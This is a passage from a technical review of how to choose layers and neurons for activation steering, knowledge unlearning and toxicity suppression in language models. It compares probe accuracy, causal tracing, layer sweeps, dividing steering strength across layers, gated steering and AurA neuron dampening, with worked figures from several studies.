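| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

Wang, Dang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap between the layer that is best for reading and the layers that are best for steering, and attribute it mainly to position. But that ratio (0.549 to 0.021) compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Each of the four layers received the full push, so the total intervention was about four times as large. Moving a single push from layer 27 to layer 18 gained 0.131, and steering at all four layers gained another 0.397, three times as much. In *Stories in Space* (2026), too, steering changed behaviour when applied over a range of layers, but not when applied only at a single layer near the probes'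 best.

The comparison between single layers is also uncertain. The effect at layer 18 is only 0.021 and its interval includes zero, so dividing by it gives a ratio that could easily have been 10 or 100.

A sweep in the same study is more convincing because it steered only one layer at a time. It covered all 28 layers, with three emotions, two strengths, five random seeds and 20 prompts. The effect peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040), and steering any of the last three layers had almost no effect. The layer where the probe performed best was still a poor place to steer.

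Probe accuracy still gave some indication of where to steer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probes reached 95 per cent of their peak accuracy by layer 20, close to where steering worked best. Choosing the first layer where a probe nearly reaches its peak accuracy would have worked here, although nobody set that rule in advance. Wang, Dang and colleagues had preregistered that the reading and steering layers would count as separate if the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers was below 0.30, or if the two peaked at least five layers apart. All three models met the second criterion, with gaps of seven to ten layers, but none met the first, as the correlations were between 0.36 and 0.55.

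They also conclude that the best steering layer always falls between relative depths of 0.48 and 0.74. Three models are a small sample for such a claim, and one of them, MiniCPM-o-4.5, barely responded to joy steering. Even with four layers, the effect was +0.022, with an interval that included zero, so the location of its steering peak may be mostly noise.

The exact layer where a probe scores highest may mean little, as in Liu's medical study. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a layer about 44 per cent of the way through each of three models before testing. Averaged over three concepts, probes at that layer scored within 0.004 of the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the best layer for steering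 Llama-3.1-8B could come well before the best layer for detection, and that both depended on the behaviour and the data.

There is less evidence from suppression. In *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues shortlisted layers by how well they separated responses with and without an unwanted persona, then tested each one by subtracting the persona's direction there. Layer 42 of a Gemma model separated hallucinating responses perfectly, but subtraction there lowered the hallucination score by only 1.5 points. For sycophancy in a Llama model, separation ranked layer 15 first, and the researchers chose layer 16 after the subtraction test, where the score fell from 100 to 56.8. Without the test, separation would have been only one layer off for sycophancy but badly misleading for hallucination.

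### Cases where locating helped

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, studied speech recognition models, whose error rates differ between groups of speakers. At each layer, they steered the activations for a group with more errors towards those for a group with fewer, and compared the benefit with a probe's accuracy at that layer. For age in HuBERT, the rank correlation between the two across layers was 0.64, and the probe did best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. For sex or gender in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and the corresponding best layers were 9 and 23.

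The HuBERT result shows that probes can sometimes rank layers well, but steering those layers helped very little. In the follow-up test for age, steering reduced the share of misrecognised words by 0.44 percentage points, compared with a gap of 9.9 points between the two groups. Steering did not achieve a reduction of 0.7 points in any of the 22 follow-up tests, even though the researchers had picked most of the settings because they looked promising in earlier sweeps.

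Tracing was of more practical use in *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for removing hazardous or private knowledge by changing weights. It scores the MLP in each layer by the average probability that restoring its output brings back:

$$\mathrm{CE}_l = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(p_{\text{restored}}^{(i)}(t,l) - p_{\text{noisy}}^{(i)}\big),$$

where $B$ is the number of prompts and $T$ the number of tokens in each. The method keeps the ten highest-scoring layers, starts from the middle of that list, and draws a window of four adjacent layers around it. If more than half of the window is in the top ten, those are the layers to change. Otherwise the window moves to the next deeper layer on the list. For example, if the top ten were layers 2 to 11, the starting point would be layer 7 and the window would be layers 6 to 9.

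Fang and colleagues selected layers 6 to 9 after comparing layers. Changing them removed the target knowledge with little damage, and other choices between layers 4 and 9 also worked well. Changing layers 12 to 15 or 21 to 24 did not remove it. The complete method reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions from 51.6 to 28.0 per cent, where guessing would score 25, and its MMLU score only from 58.1 to 57.1.

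The highest scores were at layers 3 to 6, but changing those layers removed little knowledge and did severe damage. Fang and colleagues suggest that the first of these layers handle general features that many tasks need. They had already noticed that position mattered and designed their window rule to avoid those first layers, so the good result for layers 6 to 9 is partly due to that design. Tracing narrowed the search to the early part of the network, and the researchers chose the layers within it by trial and error.

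The scores also looked much the same for general facts, questions about Harry Potter and recent news. One tracing run per model is therefore enough, but the similarity suggests that the score reflects the model's general layout more than the location of any particular piece of knowledge. This fits with Hase and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer matters a great deal, while the tracing result for an individual fact hardly matters. Tracing Zephyr-7B took two hours and ten minutes. One round of unlearning took about 18 minutes including preparation, so testing seven different layers directly would have taken about the same time, not counting evaluation.

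Tracing has also had a small advantage in models that handle images. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 95.2 per cent of edits at traced layers of Gemma 3 succeeded, compared with 94.8 per cent at the last three layers. However, the last layers are a weak baseline, and the paper did not test randomly chosen layers.

### Why the two can differ

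A probe can succeed by using information that the model does not use. In one of the Whisper tests, steering raised the share of clips that a probe at the last encoder layer assigned to the other gender from 5 to 97 per cent, but the word error rate improved by only 0.24 points. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction computed as a difference of averages perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, but steering with it made the model fabricate more answers about the invented ones. The direction seems to have captured differences in how the prompts were built.

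Probes also favour directions with little noise, even if the behaviour barely depends on them. The standard formula for the direction $w$ that best separates two groups is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-),$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the group averages and $\Sigma$ describes the variation within the groups. Suppose the averages differ by 2 on one coordinate and by 0.2 on another, with variances of 4 and 0.01. The weights are then 2/4 = 0.5 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, so the probe relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, where the groups differ least. A layer can score well because of one such quiet coordinate. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions between this one and the plain difference of averages while holding side effects constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions closer to the difference of averages than probing did. Billa's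 probes, which did well at every layer, may have benefited from the same effect.

Timing is another reason. As in the toy model with two blocks, the clearest reading may come after a layer has already copied the information elsewhere. For added emotions the problem is that too few layers remain to act on the change. Wang, Dang and colleagues propose that the steering effect at layer $l$ depends on both how readable the concept is and how much of the network is left:

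$$\text{effect}(l) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(l) - \theta)\cdot\max(0,\ L_{\max} - l - \tau),$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the last layer and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are thresholds. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for the formula is thin. They chose both thresholds separately for each model to predict a single number, the best layer. Even so, the prediction was nine layers off for MiniCPM, after an exact match for Qwen and a miss of one layer for Phi-4.

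An edit can also change a behaviour at a layer that plays no part in producing it. Every layer adds to the same stream, so the model's preference between two answers is roughly the sum of the layers' contributions. If layers 16 to 20 together add 4 points in favour of "Spain", an edit at layer 6 that adds 6 points for "Sweden" will change the answer without changing those layers. Hase and colleagues give a similar explanation for ROME's success at so many layers, though they note that it is surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

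A successful intervention is poor evidence of where a behaviour is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested this with attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. Steering those heads with a simple method gave very different results from steering random ones. But when the researchers searched for the best edit at each set of heads, 16 random heads often did just as well.

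Many layers may work if the goal is only to change the output. But an edit that overrides a fact leaves it in the network, which is a problem if the information itself has to be removed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), a partial reply to Hase and colleagues, distinguished the components that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. Tracing methods based on the output tended to pick the second group, where edits were less robust. Editing the lookup components kept the fact out of the residual stream, so the model could not express it in another format either.

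## Testing layers by intervening, and setting their number and strength

Probes and tracing can narrow the search, but the only way to learn how changing a layer affects a behaviour is to change it and look at the output. Researchers usually do this with a layer sweep, whose standard form comes from contrastive activation addition, a method Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method adds a difference of average activations at one layer, chosen with a new sweep for each behaviour.

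With 200 prompts, a full sweep of 32 layers at five strengths takes 32 × 5 × 200 = 32,000 responses. Many of those responses test layers and strengths that a smaller test could have ruled out.

### A sweep in two passes

A cheaper procedure starts with a coarse grid and then looks more closely around the best result:

1. Set the limit on side effects and put 200 prompts aside for the final test.
2. Subtract the vector at every fourth layer, at three widely spaced strengths, on 50 prompts. Express each strength as a fraction of the normal activation length at that layer, so that depths are comparable. In a 32-layer model this takes 8 × 3 × 50 = 1,200 responses.
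3. Take the layer that suppressed the behaviour most within the limit, plus three layers on either side. Try these seven layers at five closely spaced strengths on 200 prompts, which takes 7,000 responses.
4. Choose the layer and strength with the most suppression within the limit.
5. Test that choice on the prompts put aside, alongside the unchanged model and a random direction. Report these results, because the winning score in step 4 is partly luck. This takes 600 responses.

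The total, including the final test, is 8,800 responses, a little over a quarter of the full sweep. Measuring side effects takes additional compute. MMLU alone has thousands of questions, so it makes sense to run it only on combinations that suppress the behaviour well.

The coarse pass can point to the wrong layer. If a behaviour remains on 20 per cent of responses, 50 prompts give a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so two layers that differ by a few points should both go through to the next pass. The best layer may also fall between two points on the grid. Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, swept the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, to find where steering best made it refuse certain questions. The refusal rate was 4.6 per cent at layer 16, 8.0 per cent at layer 17 and 7.8 per cent at layer 18. With a grid that included layer 16 but not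 the next two, they would have missed almost half of the effect.

Guang and colleagues strengthened refusal to suppress the disclosure of memorised facts about particular people. They wrote the steering into one MLP matrix, then trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding refusals on the forget set and correct answers on similar questions that the model should still handle. They ranked layers by how often the steered model refused, which is sensible here because reinforcement learning can only reward refusals that the model already produces occasionally. In the 8-billion-parameter version, steering alone barely lowered accuracy on the forget set, from 55.0 to 54.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 48.3 per cent, and the two together to 30.8 per cent. The best layer for preparing a model for further training may not be the best one for suppressing a behaviour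 directly.

The choice of layer 17 over layer 18 rests on a difference of 0.2 points. Reliably distinguishing 8.0 from 7.8 per cent would take roughly 145,000 responses per layer, so it is better to treat the two layers as tied. In the strength test, the model refused 1 per cent of the time at strengths of 0.2, 0.3 and 1, and 5 per cent at 3, the highest strength tested. Its score on the examples to keep was 0.54 at all four strengths. Since the best strength was the highest tested and caused no visible damage, a higher one might have worked better still. When this happens, the grid should include higher strengths.

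### Testing without judging every response

The judge is often the slowest part of a sweep. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, in *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, get round this by using pairs of texts that already exist, one from successful steering and one from unsuccessful steering. For suppression, let $y^+$ be a response that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ one that does not. The model's preference between them is

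$$D = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt. The method then estimates how much an intervention at each place in the network would change $D$. The places that would lower it most are the ones to try.

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every place. A common approximation in this kind of work is

$$\Delta D \approx (a' - a)\cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial a},$$

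where $a$ is the current activation and $a'$ the altered one. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every layer at once. The approximation is good for small changes and can fail for large ones.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested three variants on refusal, sycophancy and writing style. All three were better than probes or random choice at finding attention heads to steer. The same calculation works for whole layers, though they compared only heads. Since $D$ depends on texts written in advance, it may not predict what the model itself writes, a weakness it shares with answer probabilities. The calculation can replace the coarse pass of a sweep but not the final test.

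*COMPASS* (2026) steered attention heads to improve mathematical reasoning, so it also tested strengthening a behaviour rather than suppressing one. Steering the heads that best distinguished correct from incorrect answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent, and Qwen3-4B's from 53.8 to 30.6 per cent. Steering heads chosen instead for their effect on the output consistently raised accuracy in all three models tested.

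### Choosing several layers

Later layers can weaken the effect of changing one layer, which is a reason to change several at once, but there are many possible combinations. Nelwan and Wicaksono studied this problem in experiments on strengthening six personality traits in two 32-layer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. They asked the models yes-or-no questions and measured the probability of the answer that matched the trait. For each trait, they used 700 questions to compute the steering vectors, 200 to choose layers and 100 for testing.

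Testing all 4,960 sets of three layers on 200 questions takes 992,000 runs, whereas testing each layer on its own takes 6,400. Each run only requires reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The exhaustive search would be infeasible if each run had to generate free text.

To save compute, one can test each layer on its own and choose the three with the largest effects. Nelwan and Wicaksono first did this separately for every question, using the correct answer to measure the effects. The result was at most about 2.6 percentage points below that of the best possible set, and usually less than one point below.

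A simple model explains why this works. Suppose that each layer adds a fixed amount $z_l$ to the model's preference for the intended answer, so that

$$p = \sigma\Big(z_0 + \sum_{l \in S} z_l\Big),$$

where $z_0$ is the original preference and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a preference into a probability. A larger sum always means a higher probability, so for any single question the three layers with the largest individual effects are exactly the best set of three. The ranking can go wrong only if layers interact, meaning that a layer's contribution depends on which others are in the set.

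The layers interacted little in these experiments. The combined effect of two layers differed from the sum of their separate effects by a few thousandths on the probability scale, about a hundredth of the size of the individual effects. The steering vectors from layers 13 to 19 (counting from 0) were also similar, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. These values correspond to angles of about 50 degrees, so Nelwan and Wicaksono's description of the vectors as nearly parallel overstates their similarity. Still, unrelated directions in such a large space would have a similarity close to 0.

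Layers with similar vectors can replace one another. The low-compute ranking and the exhaustive search often chose different layers, yet the results were nearly the same. The third layer was often unnecessary. Among questions with room for improvement, the best set of three included an early layer with practically no effect in 33 per cent of cases for Llama and 61 per cent for Aya. In the remaining cases, the third layer added 8.0 points for Llama and 7.3 for Aya.

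Low interaction also helps explain why recomputing the vectors after each choice seldom improved the selectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested. If the first intervention hardly changes the effects of the others, there is little for recomputing to correct.

### When three good layers make a bad set

Nobody can choose layers this way in practice, because it requires the correct answer to each new question. An ordinary sweep averages the effects over many questions and uses the same layers for all of them. For the trait "phenomenal consciousness", which covers statements like "I have some kind of conscious experience", the layers with the best average effects in Llama gave these results:

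| Layers steered | Average probability of the matching answer |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| Best one | 89.2% |
| Best two | 88.7% |
| Best three | 73.6% |

Each of the three layers had one of the largest average effects when steered alone, but steering all three together made the model worse than no steering. Overfitting can't explain this, since Nelwan and Wicaksono measured the averages on the test questions themselves.

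The simple model above shows how it can happen. Take two invented questions. The matching answer to question A is "Yes", and the model leans slightly towards "No" ($z_0 = -1$). The matching answer to question B is "No", and the model is already almost certain of it ($z_0 = 5$). Suppose that every layer's vector pushes the model towards "Yes" by 2, which helps on A and hurts on B:

| Layers steered | Question A | Question B | Average | Average with divided strength |
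|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 26.9% | 63.1% | 87.2% |

Intervening on one layer seems harmless on question B, because the logistic function is nearly flat where the model is almost certain. Intervening on three layers moves the function's input out of the flat region, and the answer flips. Testing one layer at a time can't reveal this, however many questions are used.

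The real data fit this explanation. Llama gave the matching answer a probability below 99 per cent on 47 of the 100 consciousness questions, and on those, intervening on the best three layers raised that probability by 23.8 points on average. The average across all 100 questions fell by 8.1 points, so the other 53 must have lost an average of about 36 points, if both figures come from the same three layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono also found that, for every trait tested on Llama, fixed layers helped on questions where the matching answer was "Yes" and hurt where it was "No".

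They counted changed answers in 2,400 evaluations across both models, all six traits and two ways of setting the strength. With one fixed layer, steering corrected 140 answers and spoiled 12. With three it corrected 223 and spoiled 96, and with five it corrected 228 and spoiled 249. Going from three layers to five therefore corrected only 5 more answers but spoiled 153 more.

For suppression, the questions that the model already answered well correspond to prompts on which it already behaves properly. A sweep that uses only prompts that provoke the behaviour would miss damage to the model's responses on these other prompts. The test should include both kinds of prompt, and the layers finally chosen need to be tested together.

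### Dividing the strength among layers

In those experiments each layer received the full vector, so three layers meant three times the push. Nelwan and Wicaksono also tried dividing the strength by the square root of the number of layers $K$:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}.$$

With four layers, each receives half of the vector. At full strength, the four layers with the best average effects lowered the probability of the matching answer by 4.0 points, averaged over the six traits in Llama. At half strength, the same procedure raised it by 10.1 points.

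The last column of the table with the two invented questions shows why. With three layers, the total push is $3 \times 2/\sqrt3 \approx 3.5$ instead of 6. Question A still gains most of what it can, and question B stays on the right side. In the real experiment on consciousness, dividing the strength reduced the gain from three layers only from 23.8 to 21.5 points on the questions with room for improvement.

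The square root is exactly right for perpendicular vectors. For $K$ vectors of equal length $\|v\|$ and average cosine similarity $\rho$, the length of their sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_{l \in S} v_l\Big\| = \|v\|\sqrt{K + K(K-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho = 0$, this is $\sqrt K$ times the length of one vector, and dividing by $\sqrt K$ keeps the total the same as for a single layer. With three layers and $\rho = 0.65$, as in the middle of Llama, the sum is 2.6 times as long as one vector. Dividing by $\sqrt 3$ (about 1.7) leaves it 1.5 times as long, so keeping the total constant would mean dividing by 2.6 instead. The calculation ignores differences in length between layers and how the layers in between change the push, so it only gives a starting point for testing several strengths.

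Dividing the steering strength across layers can matter more than choosing which layers to steer. Nelwan and Wicaksono also steered all 32 layers at once. At full strength, this lowered the probability of the matching answer by 12 to 32 points on the six Llama traits, and in one example the model wrote only exclamation marks. With the strength divided by $\sqrt{32}$, it raised the probability by 9.2 points on average. Steering the best single layer at full strength raised it by 7.8 points, and steering the best four layers with divided strength raised it by 10.1. Choosing the best four layers therefore gained only about one point over steering all 32 with divided strength, though it harmed fluency less, raising perplexity by an average of 3.2 instead of 5.2.

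In Aya, by contrast, steering all 32 layers had almost no effect at either strength, while steering only the best layer gained about 2 points on average. Steering some of Aya's layers may counteract steering others, but the experiments don't establish this. They do show that a weak intervention on every layer is a useful baseline, because if it does as well as intervening on the chosen layers, selecting them has added little.

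### Choosing layers for each input

A fixed set of layers is a compromise between inputs. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how much is lost through this compromise in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They used 13 sets of two-answer questions and seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each layer, they fitted a straight line to the difference in log-probability between the answers as the strength varied, and used its slope to measure success. A steep slope means a large overall difference between adding the vector, which should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it, which should suppress it. A layer could therefore score well by being good at only one of these.

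Using the best layer for each question made the slope 55 per cent higher in Llama and 86 per cent higher in Qwen than using the best fixed layer. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen. These gains are upper limits, because finding the best layer for a question requires testing different layers on that question.

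Gadgil and colleagues instead turned each prompt into a vector with a separate text-embedding model and trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from that vector. The training labels came from a sweep that tested about 400 questions per behaviour at every layer. Choosing a fixed layer already requires such a sweep, but ordinary selection averages the results across questions. The method therefore adds only the time to train and run the predictor, which is less than a minute for training and less than a second per prompt.

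Intervening on the predicted layers raised the slope by 19 per cent in Llama and 12 per cent in Qwen, well short of the possible gains. The share of questions that moved in the intended direction rose from 75 to 85 per cent in Llama, but only from 83 to 85 per cent in Qwen. The predictor also helped when extra text in the prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

On longer answers about safety, intervening at the fixed layer in Llama was slightly counterproductive, with a slope just below zero. Using the predicted layers made the slope positive, but only 56 per cent of those examples moved in the right direction, up from 48. This test compared the probabilities of given responses and did not assess how safe the model's own responses were.

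Nelwan and Wicaksono asked what such a predictor learns. They trained a similar one to rank the layers for each question, then compared it with a much simpler method, which uses a classifier to predict whether the matching answer is "Yes" or "No" and then applies one of two fixed sets of three layers. The table gives the average gain over the six traits, in percentage points, on questions where the model's confidence was below 99 per cent. All methods used three layers at full strength.

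| How the layers were chosen | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set for all questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed sets, chosen by the predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Three layers predicted for each question | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Three best single layers for each question (needs the correct answer) | 31.4 | 18.3 |
| Best of all 4,960 sets for each question (needs the correct answer) | 32.5 | 21.7 |

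Predicting the answer gave nearly all of the available benefit. In Llama, ranking the layers for each question did no better than switching between two sets of layers, and in Aya it did considerably worse. But the two sets came from an exhaustive search. When Nelwan and Wicaksono gave both methods the same budget of 6,400 runs, switching between two sets still won all 12 comparisons in Aya but lost eight of 12 in Llama.

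The best layers differ slightly between questions with the same answer. For one Llama trait, a wish to have a large impact on the world, intervening on each question's own best layers gained 33.0 points. Using the best layers from another question with the same answer gained 30.0, and using those from a question with the opposite answer gained 13.0. Most of the variation therefore came from the direction in which the answer had to move. Nelwan and Wicaksono did not rerun the method from *Where to Steer*, so it is unknown whether this also explains the gains reported there.

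They also let the number of layers vary. Their procedure starts with the top-ranked layer and keeps adding the next one, up to five in total, as long as the predicted answer becomes more likely. It stops early if the model starts putting its probability on words other than "Yes" and "No". On average it used 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya, with nearly the same gains as three layers. Most of the improvement in fluency came from a single trait in Llama, the wish to create allies. For that trait, the perplexity increase fell from 45 to 20, but the gain in the trait also fell, from 15.9 to 10.6 points.

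### Letting the strength vary with the text

Free text has no "Yes" or "No" to predict. The nearest equivalent is to predict whether the text needs suppression at all. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues do this at every layer and every token, and they tested the method on suppressing toxicity. If $x$ is a token's activation and $T_l(x)$ is the activation after ordinary steering, their method uses

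$$x \leftarrow \big(1 - g_l(x)\big)\,x + g_l(x)\,T_l(x), \qquad g_l(x) = \sigma(\theta_l \cdot x + b_l).$$

The gate $g_l$ is a classifier for layer $l$, with weights $\theta_l$ and a constant $b_l$. Its value is close to 1 when the activation resembles those from toxic text and close to 0 when it resembles those from ordinary text. A gate value of 0.2 applies a fifth of the intervention.

The researchers trained the gates on only 32 toxic and 32 ordinary sentences. They first reduced the activations to the five directions of greatest variation, to limit the risk of separating the two groups by chance. They also averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, because it is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic.

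For each method, they then chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by no more than 5 per cent and lowering the MMLU score by no more than 3 per cent of its original value. These are the shares of toxic responses with a difference-of-averages vector:

| Model | No steering | Fixed strength | Gated strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
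| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The gate also improved two other steering methods on all three models. The strengths were set using the same test prompts as the results, so the figures in both columns are probably a little optimistic.

The gates can partly determine which layers to steer. One option is to skip any layer whose classifier is less accurate than a set threshold. For toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found no benefit in skipping any, so they steered every layer and let the gates set the strength. When they steered a model away from the subject of bananas, the classifiers' accuracy varied widely between layers, and they used only layers whose classifiers were more than 75 per cent accurate.

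Gating also divides the strength among layers automatically, because each gate reads activations that earlier layers have already steered. Suppose three gates would all be at 0.9 on a toxic passage without steering. If steering at the first layer makes the text look less toxic, the second gate might open to 0.4 and the third to 0.1, for a total of 1.4 instead of 2.7. How well this works depends on how accurately the classifiers, which were trained on unsteered activations, judge steered ones. When the researchers trained the gates and steering together, so that the gates learned from steered activations, results improved in Gemma but not in the two Qwen models. This suggests that the mismatch does limited harm.

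If a classifier cannot tell toxic text from non-toxic text, its gate stays near 0.5 everywhere, and the method becomes ordinary steering at about half strength.

The side-effect tests in this study may miss some damage. Wikipedia text and MMLU questions are seldom toxic, so the gates stay nearly closed on them and the model is almost unchanged. Any harm would appear mainly in responses where the gates open. For example, in the banana experiment, the researchers gave the model a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas and tried three steering methods. Without gates, two of the three continuations still mentioned bananas, and the third was about eating strings. With gates and twice the strength, all three avoided bananas, but one turned into a description of text files. Any intervention that switches itself on needs coherence tests on the responses in which it was active.

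## Suppressing individual neurons in selected layers

Neuron suppression reduces the activations of only those neurons in a layer most closely tied to the unwanted behaviour. A steering vector, by contrast, usually changes every coordinate of a layer's activations, including many that have little to do with the behaviour. Neuron suppression requires a score for ranking the neurons and a rule for which layers to search.

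### Scoring a neuron

AurA (short for "AUROC adaptation"), the usual starting point for this kind of work, scores each neuron by how well it detects toxic text. Suau and colleagues ran 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments through a model and recorded each neuron's highest activation in each comment. A neuron's score is its AUROC, the probability that a random toxic comment produces a higher value than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 means the neuron does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. For example, if a neuron peaks at 3 and 5 on two toxic comments and at 1 and 4 on two harmless ones, the toxic value is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

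Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score neurons by how active they are on the forget set compared with the retain set:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I_{\text{forget}}(n)}{I_{\text{retain}}(n) + \epsilon},$$

where $I$ is usually the neuron's average absolute activation and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the aim is to remove coding ability, a neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6.

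Both of these scores measure what a neuron responds to. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) instead measures a neuron's output, by computing the cosine similarity between its output vector and the direction of a toxicity probe. The two approaches can give different results. For example, AurA would dampen a neuron that fires on insults even if that neuron pushes the model towards a calm reply.

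### One ranking, a quota or a restricted search

The simplest rule pools the neurons from all layers and takes the $k$ with the highest scores. Suau and colleagues used this rule in the MPT-7B experiment where zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons, or 0.3 per cent of the roughly 655,000 candidates, backfired. A single ranking avoids having to choose layers in advance, but the scores must be comparable across depths. AUROC is suitable because it depends only on the order of a neuron's own values. Average activation alone would favour layers with large activations, though dividing by the retain set's average removes much of this bias.

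Even when scores are comparable across layers, a single cut-off can concentrate the suppression in a few of them. Suppose a model has 32 layers of 10,000 neurons each, with an average AUROC of 0.5 in every layer. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 in 31 layers and 0.08 in the other. If the scores are normally distributed within each layer, a cut-off of 0.70 selects about 62 neurons from the layer with the larger spread and about 10 from the other 31 combined.

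Suppressing many neurons in one layer is right if the behaviour depends on that layer. But the layer's neurons might just detect swear words well and have little influence on what the model writes. Suppressing so many in one layer may also disturb that layer more than suppressing a few in each would.

A quota prevents this by selecting the same share of neurons from every layer. In the example, it would select two or three per layer, but it would leave about 60 of the best detectors untouched and suppress weaker ones elsewhere. A cap on the number selected from any one layer might be a good compromise.

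The remaining option is to search only some layers, chosen with a sweep, or the outputs of only one of the MLP's weight matrices. AurA's candidates include the outputs of both matrices. In each layer of MPT-7B, the first matrix gives 16,384 neurons in the usual sense, and the second gives the 4,096 coordinates that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Each of these coordinates mixes the contributions of many neurons, and restricting the search to the first matrix would exclude them.

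Before large language models existed, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) restricted the search to one layer in *Fine-Pruning*, where they tried to remove backdoors from image and speech classifiers. A backdoor makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign. The defender doesn't know the trigger and so has no forget set. *Fine-Pruning* therefore ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activation on clean inputs and removes the least active first, assuming that the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs leave idle. This gives the same ranking as Pochinkov and Schoots's ratio with the numerator held constant.

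An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also activate. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg therefore fine-tuned the network on clean data after pruning it. In some cases, the combination reduced the attack's success rate to zero while lowering accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4 per cent.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) also got the best results at a late layer when they compared all 12 layers of GPT-2 in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They fine-tuned the model to name the emotion in a text, then zeroed the units most active for one emotion, one layer at a time. These units were coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons inside an MLP. At layer 1, accuracy on the target emotion fell by only 11 points. At layers 2 and 3, it fell by about 70 points, but accuracy on the other emotions also fell by more than 50. Layer 12 gave the best balance, as accuracy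 fell by 57 points on the target emotion and 6 on the others.

This result may not carry over to behaviours like toxicity, because the model had to produce the emotion's name as its next token, and the choice of token forms in the last layers. The papers on AurA and SGM, a later method that uses AurA's formula, don't compare different sets of layers.

### How AurA works and what it achieves

AurA multiplies each neuron's activation by a factor that depends on its score:

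$$\alpha_m = \begin{cases} 2(1-\mathrm{AUROC}_m) & \text{if } \mathrm{AUROC}_m > 0.5,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With AurA, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps 20% of its activation, and one with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80%. The strongest detectors that Suau and colleagues found kept roughly 20% to 30%, so AurA silenced none of them completely. Users don't have to choose a strength or a number of neurons. The method covers the MLP matrices in every layer (two per layer in older models, three in Llama 2 and Mistral-7B) and doesn't change attention.

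The graded factor makes it safe to include so many neurons. With 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments, the AUROC of a neuron that carries no information has a standard error of about 0.014. About half of such neurons will score above 0.5 by chance, but AurA multiplies a typical one by about 0.98, which changes almost nothing. When Suau and colleagues zeroed every neuron above 0.5 in MPT-7B, perplexity rose from 6 to more than 1,000. Dampening them all by one fixed factor had the same result.

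The researchers tested AurA on seven base models by having each one continue 5,000 prompts 25 times. The table gives the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. To choose how many neurons to zero, the researchers searched for the number that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than 2.

| Model | Toxicity: unchanged | Toxicity: zeroing | Toxicity: AurA | Perplexity: unchanged | Perplexity: zeroing | Perplexity: AurA |
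|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 38.2% | 34.8% | 28.9% | 29.1 | 28.9 | 28.1 |
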